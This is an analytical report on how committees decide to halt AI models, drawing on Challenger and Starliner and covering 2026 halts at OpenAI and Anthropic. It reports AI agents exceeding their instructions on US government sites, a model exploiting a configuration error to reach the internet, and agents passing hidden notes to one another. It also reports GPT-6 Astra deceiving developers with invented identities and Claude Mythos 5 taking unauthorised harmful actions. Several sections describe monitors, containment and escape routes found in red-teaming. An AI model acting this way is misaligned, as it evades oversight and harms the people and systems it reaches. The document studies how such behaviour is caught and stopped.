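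A committee deciding whether to halt an AI model would struggle to calculate a stopping boundary. The O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs used in clinical trials work because statisticians know how widely results vary when a drug has no effect. The equivalent for AI would be how often safe models fail the same test, and measuring that would require a set of models already known to be safe. Without one, a committee can fix a threshold before it sees the results, but it cannot say how many false halts that threshold will cause.

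## NASA's launch decisions and the go/no-go poll

Launch managers also have no control group, and they have to decide by a set hour. At NASA, the US space agency, the last check is the go/no-go poll, in which each station answers aloud in turn and one "no-go" holds the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the poll as a model for AI companies and write that "nobody has to win the argument." But objectors can hold a launch this way only if someone asks them. On the night before the shuttle Challenger's last flight, four managers decided their company's answer without polling the engineers who opposed the launch.

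### Open voting with a veto

Voting aloud and in turn exposes people to herding, but the veto prevents the majority from overruling a lone objector. The table shows how these two features interact in the five-member committee if one "no-go" halts the model. As in the jury examples, the model is as likely to be misaligned as safe, and both errors are equally bad.

| How members vote | Missed halts | False halts |
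|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own evidence | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| Each also weighs the answers she has heard | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Each considers only the cases where her vote decides | 11.1% | 37.2% |

People who follow earlier answers instead of their own judgment can herd only toward "go", because the first "no-go" stops the launch. Two "go" answers are enough to start the herding, so polling twenty such people is no safer than polling two.

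These figures assume that everyone is judging the same thing, but launch stations mostly answer for different systems. A "go" from the weather officer gives a booster engineer no information about the seals. A veto makes more sense in this case because four sound systems cannot make up for a fifth that fails. Suppose one of five systems has a fatal flaw, and each station answers "no-go" 80% of the time if its own system is flawed and 20% if it is sound. The one-vote rule would stop 91.8% of such launches, while a majority rule would stop only 15.0%. The one-vote rule would also hold about two-thirds of launches with no flawed system, although a station with good instruments should raise far fewer false alarms than the 20% assumed here.

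An AI company could gain the same advantage by making each committee member responsible for a separate danger, such as hacking or deception. If all five members have read the same report, giving each of them a veto mostly raises the chance that one of them will misread it and use the veto by mistake.

Answering aloud also helps because everyone has to speak, so the chair cannot mistake silence for agreement. But an objector must stop the launch in front of colleagues who have just approved it. Since nobody can outvote her, anyone determined to launch has to change the objector's mind or keep her out of the poll.

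### How the group narrowed before Challenger

Challenger was due to launch from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Hot gas had leaked past these seals on earlier flights, and the worst leak had come on the coldest one, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for this launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

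The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the launch decision from testimony. Managers polled the launch team at about 1 p.m. on 27 January, and nobody raised a concern about the boosters. The engineers in Utah met to discuss the forecast an hour and a half later.

| Time in Florida | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5:45 p.m. | Staff from Thiokol and NASA | Thiokol favours a delay |
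| 8:45 p.m. | 34 people at three sites | Thiokol advises against launching below 53°F |
| 10:30 p.m. | 14 Thiokol staff in Utah, off the line | Two engineers argue against launching |
| End of the break | Four of the 14, all vice-presidents | They decide to recommend launching |
| 11 p.m. | The full call again | Nobody objects |

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented the advice against launching. Joseph Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was appalled by the advice, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. Others in Florida remembered Mulloy asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said the quotation was taken out of context. The shuttle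 had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch.

Hardy added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in practice gave Thiokol a veto. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about 30. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this.

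In Utah, the senior manager, Jerald Mason, began by saying they had to make a management decision. The engineers Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly went through their evidence again for the managers, with Thompson sketching the joint on a pad and Boisjoly showing photographs from earlier flights. Each stopped when he realised he was not getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision. Boisjoly testified that he "was never asked nor polled".

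Most of the other engineers kept quiet. One of them, Robert Ebeling, said ten years later that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center. Boisjoly heard no engineer speak in favour of launching, but he acknowledged that some people later said they had supported the decision. Nobody knows, therefore, how a majority vote of all 14 would have gone. Under the poll's rule, either Boisjoly or Thompson could have held the launch alone. That also makes the rule easy to defeat, because leaving out the only objectors always reverses the result.

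When Thiokol rejoined the call, Kilminster read out the case for launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. His question let silence count as consent, whereas a poll would have required each person to say "go". McDonald urged the NASA managers beside him to delay, during the break and again after the call, but not on the line. Before the break, he had made one remark to everyone on the call, about a backup seal, which Hardy took as support for launching.

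Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention Thiokol's objections. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known about the objections. Thomas said he would have held the launch if he had known, though that is easy to say after an accident. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing everyone aboard.

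### Proving it safe or proving it unsafe

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to show they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of the commissioners, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail.

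When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the result. Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify the danger, and someone on the call noted gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. NASA officials later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. That was a reasonable objection to a claim that the seals would fail, but it did not address the engineers' worry that nobody knew how the seals would behave so far below the temperature of any earlier flight.

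The loss ratio used earlier to choose a threshold shows how much the shift in the burden of proof mattered. If losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, managers should hold the launch whenever the chance of disaster is above about 0.1%. Managers who hold it only when they are 95% sure of disaster act as if a needless delay were 19 times as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Demanding proof of failure implies something like that ratio, though nobody on the call believed it.

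Thiokol at first wanted to delay the launch only until noon or the afternoon. By the second call, the argument was about a minimum temperature of 53°F, which Mulloy feared could delay launches until April. NASA could have postponed one launch and debated the general limit later. An AI company should likewise decide whether to pause one model for a few days separately from whether to adopt a new safety standard, because people who would readily accept the pause may oppose the standard.

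The burden of proof shifted again the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, feared that flying ice could damage its heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran the company's shuttle work from California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. The managers told the 9 a.m. meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich asked them for their position, heard no request to stop, and went ahead. Another commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, remarked that "maybe" was not an answer at the launch conferences he had attended. The commissioners found Rockwell's advice ambiguous but also criticised NASA for appearing to require proof of danger. A chair can prevent this by counting anything short of a plain "go" as "no-go".

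### Starliner's return without its crew

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a test flight meant to last about eight days. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach. NASA spent the summer deciding whether to bring the pair home in Starliner or keep them on the station until a SpaceX capsule could return them in February 2025.

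NASA made the decision on 24 August at a review led by Ken Bowersox, its head of space operations. NASA (2024) had explained beforehand that staff could present formal dissents at this meeting for the leadership to reconcile. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) lists the 12 offices and officials polled, including the space station and commercial crew programmes, flight operations, the agency's engineering and safety centre, the directors of four field centres, and separate authorities for engineering, crew health and safety. All 12 favoured bringing the capsule back empty.

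Boeing took part in the review, but the unanimous count covered only NASA. According to SpaceNews, Bowersox said the company was willing to fly Starliner with or without a crew. In 1986 NASA had pressed a contractor to reconsider its refusal, but in 2024 NASA could refuse without Boeing's agreement. Boeing had already lost $1.6 billion on Starliner, which was a reason to discount its confidence. NASA (2024) reported that NASA and Boeing both polled "go" at a later review for undocking the empty capsule.

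*Whither Starliner?* (The Space Review, 2024) reports that NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, spoke in mid-August of "combating organizational silence". At that stage, managers asked colleagues whether they had enough data for a good decision, and most said no. Officials said there had been no formal dissents because there was no consensus to dissent from. Asking about the data first is a sensible way to draw out doubts, since nobody has to contradict a proposal the boss already supports.

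By 24 August the disagreement no longer showed in the vote, which was 12 to 0, although Bowersox and Steve Stich, the commercial crew manager, called the decision very close. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, was "a little surprised that the vote was unanimous". It is impossible to tell from the count whether discussion persuaded the doubters or they just went along with the others.

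NASA acted without proof that the thrusters would fail because, Stich said, there was "just too much uncertainty" in predicting their performance. A second capsule made this caution practical, though NASA had to take two other astronauts off the next mission to free their seats. Many companies deciding whether to halt an AI model will have a similar fallback, because they can keep an older model in service.

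The meetings before the vote were worse than officials admitted at the time. Stich said in 2024 that they had been tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". NASA later commissioned an independent investigation, and 66 people gave interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes one of them as saying, "There was yelling in meetings." Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe instead of Boeing having to show it was safe, and one likened opposing the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill". The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it settled the crew's return. Others described colleagues berating safety engineers on muted microphones, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

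NASA's new administrator blamed advocacy on behalf of the Starliner programme and too little involvement by senior leaders (Isaacman 2026, *Message from Jared Isaacman*). He was judging decisions made under his predecessor, and the interviews are recollections, but several people raised the bad behaviour without prompting. Meetings that discouraged objections still led to a cautious, unanimous vote to return Starliner empty. One likely reason is that the final poll reached well beyond the commercial crew programme, to people whose success did not depend on Starliner. This is hard to prove, because the programme also voted for the empty return.

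Starliner's safe landing in September is only weak evidence that the halt was unnecessary, because if the chance of disaster had been 10%, nine landings in ten would still have been safe. Officials said at the time that none of the problems on the way down would have prevented a crew from returning safely. Investigators later concluded that one thruster failure had left the crew module with no further backup for control in one direction, so a second failure would have killed anyone aboard. Few halts can be checked even this well.

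### Overruled engineers and accepted risks

According to the engineers, managers overrode a clear warning when they approved the Challenger launch. The Rogers Commission largely agreed, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the main subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

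Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol gradually came to treat damaged O-rings as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers judged the damage acceptable, which made the next case easier to accept. She thought the managers on the call were mostly following the rules, which already reflected years of such judgments.

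Much of the testimony supports her. After a seal failed in 1985, Marshall imposed a constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for tracking anomalies between flights. Mulloy saw no need to tell Aldrich about the argument with Thiokol, because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night included why he had been comfortable with earlier flights.

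But Boisjoly had warned in writing before the accident that Thiokol risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities", in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, so he had not simply grown used to the danger. Gradual acceptance also does not explain why Lund changed his answer within half an hour. The main technical point raised during the break was a reminder that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut pieces out of them. Vaughan's explanation accounts well for why NASA was still flying these seals and why its managers found the warning unconvincing, but the engineers' account better explains Lund's reversal.

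The two accounts imply different remedies. Polling the engineers would have stopped the launch if managers overrode a warning, but if everyone had come to accept the risk, even a complete poll would have produced a unanimous "go". The formal readiness review on 15 January had a similar result, identifying no problem with the boosters.

The same pattern preceded Starliner's crewed launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the cause. A poll can reveal a danger only if someone present still considers it one. A committee overseeing AI models could guard against this by requiring staff to list, before every vote, each safety limit the company has waived and how many times.

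### The launches nobody investigates

Investigators study disasters and near-disasters, so these cases are a poor guide to how often a procedure works. Suppose engineers object before 100 of 1,000 launches and managers overrule them every time. Five of those 100 launches end in disaster, as do five of the other 900. Anyone who studied only the ten disasters would find an overruled warning before half of them, but the other 95 overruled warnings came before safe flights. The warnings would still be valuable, because the launches that engineers opposed were nine times as likely to end in disaster as the rest, but heeding them would usually have caused a needless delay.

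Hardy testified that the argument with Thiokol was much like the discussions before many earlier flights. If so, similar disputes had often ended in a safe launch, but nobody has counted them. Rockwell's warning about the ice would probably have been forgotten like those disputes if the boosters had not failed, because the ice played no part in the accident.

Researchers have studied needless delays even less, though these can also affect safety. Starliner's crewed flight had more than 30 scheduled launch attempts, which Isaacman says caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". A rule that lets any one person hold a launch may therefore make the next "no-go" harder to say, especially if most earlier holds proved unnecessary.

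## The 2026 halts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or held back work on their models at least nine times in 2026, and no committee vote is on record for any of those decisions. By contrast, the 12 offices and officials NASA polled about Starliner, and their answers, are public. The two companies did publish some of their reasons, and OpenAI has outlined who may delay a release, which narrows down who could have made some of the decisions.

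### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The directors were not voting on a model, but a committee that votes to halt one could face the same problem. The directors had enough votes and still lost because employees refused to accept the decision. Helen Toner, one of the four, left the board and now comments on halts from outside. Adam D'Angelo, another of the four, stayed and later joined the safety committee.

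The board created that committee, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it, including Altman, and added five OpenAI technical and policy experts. A fifth director, the retired general Paul Nakasone, joined in June. Six of the ten members therefore worked for OpenAI, and five of them worked under Altman, the chief executive. Any of those five who opposed a release would have had to do so in front of him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

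Four months later OpenAI rebuilt the committee. Its *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Altman and the staff members were no longer on it. The new committee was more independent but had less first-hand knowledge of the models. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams, but its members depend largely on evidence the company prepares.

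The committee became more prominent in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure as a more conventional business. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations in safety and security decisions. Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that formally controls the company, but not on the company's own board. He may attend all of the company board's meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. The other three committee members sat on the company's board. Kolter's position gives him some distance from the company's commercial decisions, but no vote on its board.

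Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Its own staff could run tests and question engineers directly, which would give the committee information to compare with the leadership's briefing.

### What the committee can stop

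OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee can order a delay alone. O'Brien describes a panel with the authority to halt releases. Kolter himself said, more mildly, that the committee could "request delays" until the company had taken certain precautions.

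The choice between letting either body delay a release and requiring both to agree could matter a lot. Suppose the committee and the board are each as accurate as the five-member majority in earlier sections, missing 5.8% of misaligned models and holding back 5.8% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either can delay a release, together they miss 0.3% of misaligned models and hold back 11.3% of safe ones. If both must agree, they miss 11.3% and hold back 0.3%. In practice the two bodies share members and evidence, so they would agree more often and the choice would matter less.

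OpenAI's description gives no threshold, quorum or rule for ties, and a committee of four can tie. If each member is right 80% of the time, the vote splits two to two in 15.4% of cases. The committee misses 18.1% of misaligned models if a tie lets the release go ahead, but only 2.7% if a tie delays it. The false-halt rate is 2.7% if a tie lets the release go ahead and 18.1% if a tie delays it.

The published power also covers only releases. Most of the 2026 halts stopped training or internal use, where the main written procedure is the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI gave the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, only an advisory role. An adviser who wants a model stopped therefore has to persuade the executives or, if they refuse, hope that the board's committee intervenes.

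In May 2026 OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The rewrite could change the advisory group's role.

### The first halts and the evidence behind them

The table lists eight of the nine halts. The ninth came at the end of November, when Anthropic postponed pre-training for its next model.

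| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped or limited | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Safer version released in June |
| July | OpenAI: internal access to a long-running model | Failures that earlier tests had missed | New tests based on those failures |
| July | OpenAI: riskier uses of frontier models in research clusters | Break-in at Hugging Face | Resumed one workload at a time |
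| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra without the new security controls | Possible critical hacking ability | Some work resumed by 18 August |
| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its next models, and its largest planned run | Safeguards needed strengthening | Training resumed after two weeks, but the largest run stayed on hold |
| Disclosed about 1 September | Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions during testing | Resumed after several weeks |
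| 25 September | OpenAI: training of its latest models | Agents exceeding their limits | Resumed by 23 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping instructions | GPT-6.2 Astra released in mid-November |

Several of these halts were over possible misuse rather than misalignment. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because outsiders could have used it to hack, a danger even if the model did exactly what they asked. OpenAI's concern about Astra in early August also began with its hacking ability. Both cases are still useful evidence of how companies decide to stop.

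*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one of the July halts. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new types of failure that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. A committee voting on the original test results would have had no reason to object, whatever its voting threshold.

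The halt after the Hugging Face break-in came too late to prevent the harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's models had also got into four other services. For months beforehand, the agents had left one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response," which comes close to admitting that it missed a chance to halt earlier. But the company was writing with hindsight, and engineers who see one odd sign usually see many others that turn out to be harmless.

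OpenAI needed much less proof to halt work on Astra than Thiokol's vice-president for engineering felt he needed to stop Challenger's launch. The company's framework classes a model's hacking ability as Critical if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level of ability. It considered that possibility serious enough to pause any internal activity with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Forlini reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, which is a stronger claim than the company made.

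The framework already required adequate safeguards while a Critical model was being developed, even if the company did not plan to release it. This is therefore the clearest case of a halt that followed a rule written in advance. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). There is no sign that the government ordered the delay.

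Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. It had used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. The large run was to wait until smaller ones had produced more evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate their output. Work on products continued.

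OpenAI did not attribute this pause to a single cause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent, Forlini reported. Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. The evidence seems to have accumulated from several sources, which can be a good reason to stop but makes it hard for an outsider to say what would have been enough.

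### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's August safeguards did not prevent another lapse. On 25 September the company paused training of its latest models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one incident, agents found developer keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they copied public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

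The Jakarta Post's later article, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), instead attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI was dealing with both problems that week. The later one better explains why OpenAI stopped training, because the model was still under development and OpenAI had told the public only five weeks earlier that it was isolating such work from the internet.

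OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again in future. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models four weeks later, after barring internet access for frontier training.

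This pause produced evidence that can help to judge it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new containment. Their findings included ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that were meant to be separate. A halt that turns up such dangers was probably not needless, even if no harm would have occurred in those four weeks without it. However, OpenAI chose the tests and what to publish about them, and a company can almost always find some flaw if it looks hard enough.

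Three days into the pause, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, a benefit that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers and calls the decision a delay. OpenAI did cancel this version, but the product line was only delayed, since the company meant to build later versions on the same base.

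Jain called the company's bar for safety and alignment "extremely high", but neither that description nor the remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" specifies a score a model must reach. A committee could not apply the bar without knowing where it was set. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds would not have defined it either, because they concern a model's capabilities, and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave.

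According to Jackson, on the day OpenAI's decision became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

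OpenAI therefore held back a new model for deceiving more than its predecessors while an older one with a worrying record of deception stayed in service. That may have been reasonable, since GPT-6.1 Astra could have been worse still and customers already depended on GPT-6 Astra. But if each model is compared only with the last one, and only a much worse model is halted, a series of slightly worse releases will gradually lower the standard, much as NASA came to accept damaged O-rings.

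OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor. On 17 November Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked the new model second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI remained near the top of the industry despite the cancellation. The next day the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. No committee vote on GPT-6.2 Astra is on record, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who rejected the earlier version also approved this one.

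### Who made OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's August announcements use "we" throughout and name no committee. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the August halts in public, and Jain explained the cancelled release. These three did not necessarily make the decisions, but all were executives or senior managers.

OpenAI's written procedures also suggest that management ordered most of the halts. The board committee's published power over releases does not cover the pauses in training and internal use, which executives could have ordered on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group or on their own authority. If the committee had a formal role, it was most likely in the delay to Astra's release and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson calls the cancellation "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI acted without an outside body, but this does not establish whether the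 committee voted, was told afterwards or had no part in it.

Kolter would not tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Members can speak more freely if nobody will quote them, but OpenAI could publish the vote count and the question without the discussion. The FDA publishes the votes of its named advisers, which is much more than would be needed here.

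Employees also had influence, though they had no vote. In the summer, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development. Nolan reports that Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter.

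By mid-August others had left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, the threat of staff leaving, which reversed the board's decision in 2023, worked in favour of a halt in 2026. That threat is not a dependable safeguard, because researchers who leave can no longer object from inside, and a company may find it easier to go ahead once its most worried employees have gone.

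### A halt that needs no committee

OpenAI's 30-minute rule replaces a vote with a default. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning.

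For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they still disagree by then, they are expected to pause it, even without a quorum or proof that the model is dangerous.

Staff should not need conclusive proof of a breach before pausing, because a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. If letting a real breach continue is 200 times as bad as a needless pause, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real breach is above about 0.5%. A majority vote on whether the breach was "probably" real would set the threshold far too high.

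How cautious the rule is depends on whether one team can clear an alarm or all three must agree, which OpenAI's description leaves open. Suppose each team judges independently, wrongly clearing 20% of real breaches and correctly clearing 80% of false alarms.

| Who can clear the alarm | Real breaches allowed to continue | False alarms that cause a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 48.8% | 0.8% |
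| All three teams together | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Teams looking at the same logs would not be independent, so the true gap would be smaller. Deciding in advance would still be worthwhile, because a research team whose experiment is at stake has a reason to dismiss an alarm as false.

Nolan describes the rule as an automatic pause, but OpenAI's own wording leaves the pause to staff. The company's wording is the better guide, and the difference matters because staff can fail to do what their employer expects, especially at night or when an important run is nearly finished. OpenAI's description also omits who may restart a paused activity and what evidence they need. These details matter because a default pause offers little protection if the person whose run was paused can lift it alone.

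According to Nolan, Anthropic's system scans a model's actions and automatically blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. Under OpenAI's procedure, a model could keep running for about an hour after the first sign of trouble if both 30-minute periods ran to their limit. Anthropic's procedure avoids this delay when the system detects the attempt. But because software alone decides to stop, false alarms interrupt work before anyone can dismiss them, which is a minor drawback when they stop only a single test task.

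Both procedures depend on detection. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and tool-based testing for models at least as capable as its model Sol, and since 7 August it has monitored every use of Astra with tools. The monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is trying to do. Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

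The rule also suits only some kinds of evidence. Staff can investigate a break-in quickly, but they could not have determined in half an hour whether GPT-6.1 Astra deceived often enough to justify cancelling its release. That required weighing the test results, which is a task for a committee.

OpenAI has proposed extending the principle to whole training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the cancellation became public, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Without the documents, the run would stop. OpenAI presents these as early guidelines and says it is still working towards full safety cases like those used in aviation. The strictness of this default would also depend on who judged the documents.

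### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic's written procedure started with fewer people. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave decisions about training and releasing more dangerous models to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. If both must approve a release, two people who judge independently and are each right 80% of the time would let through 4% of misaligned models and hold back 36% of safe ones. But if the officer defers to the chief executive, they would let through 20% of misaligned models, the same as one person deciding alone.

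Besides requesting external reviews of the company's risk reports, the trust can choose a majority of the board's directors. Anthropic created it to give this power to people with no financial stake in the company. As the replacement of the US vaccine advisers showed, whoever appoints a committee may have more influence over its later decisions than any single member. The trust could use that influence to build a more cautious board, but changing the board is too slow to stop a particular model just before its release.

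Anthropic's first major halt of the year was partial. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking ability. No AI company had restricted a new model this way before, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI was already preparing something similar. Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, called that release "deliberately more conservative".

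A limited release gives a divided committee a third option. Members who would vote no on a full release may accept a small one, and the company learns how the model behaves outside its own tests. The FDA panels' experience with conditional votes suggests that the committee should vote separately on each option, so that nobody can count support for a limited release as support for a general one. Limiting access works better against misuse than against misalignment. Choosing trustworthy customers reduces the risk that someone will use a model to attack a hospital, but a misaligned model may act without permission whoever the customer is.

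Anthropic's summer training pause addressed misalignment more directly. The company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic concluded that the model had engaged in "motivated reasoning", continuing to believe it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. It was also willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. The company tightened access to its systems and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

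The public did not hear of Anthropic's pause until around 1 September. In mid-August, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios. Judging by the dates, the pause had probably begun by then and may already have ended. Anyone who read the report as a description of what Anthropic was doing would have been misled, although the report and the pause don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can pause without being obliged to. Axios contrasted OpenAI, which was pausing, with Anthropic, which it believed was not.

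There is no record of a committee vote on the April, summer or November decisions. Lotz's article attributed the November postponement to Amodei, and it is the only one of the nine halts that a report attributed to a named person. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so the people in charge could have chosen to continue each time.

### Responses to the halts

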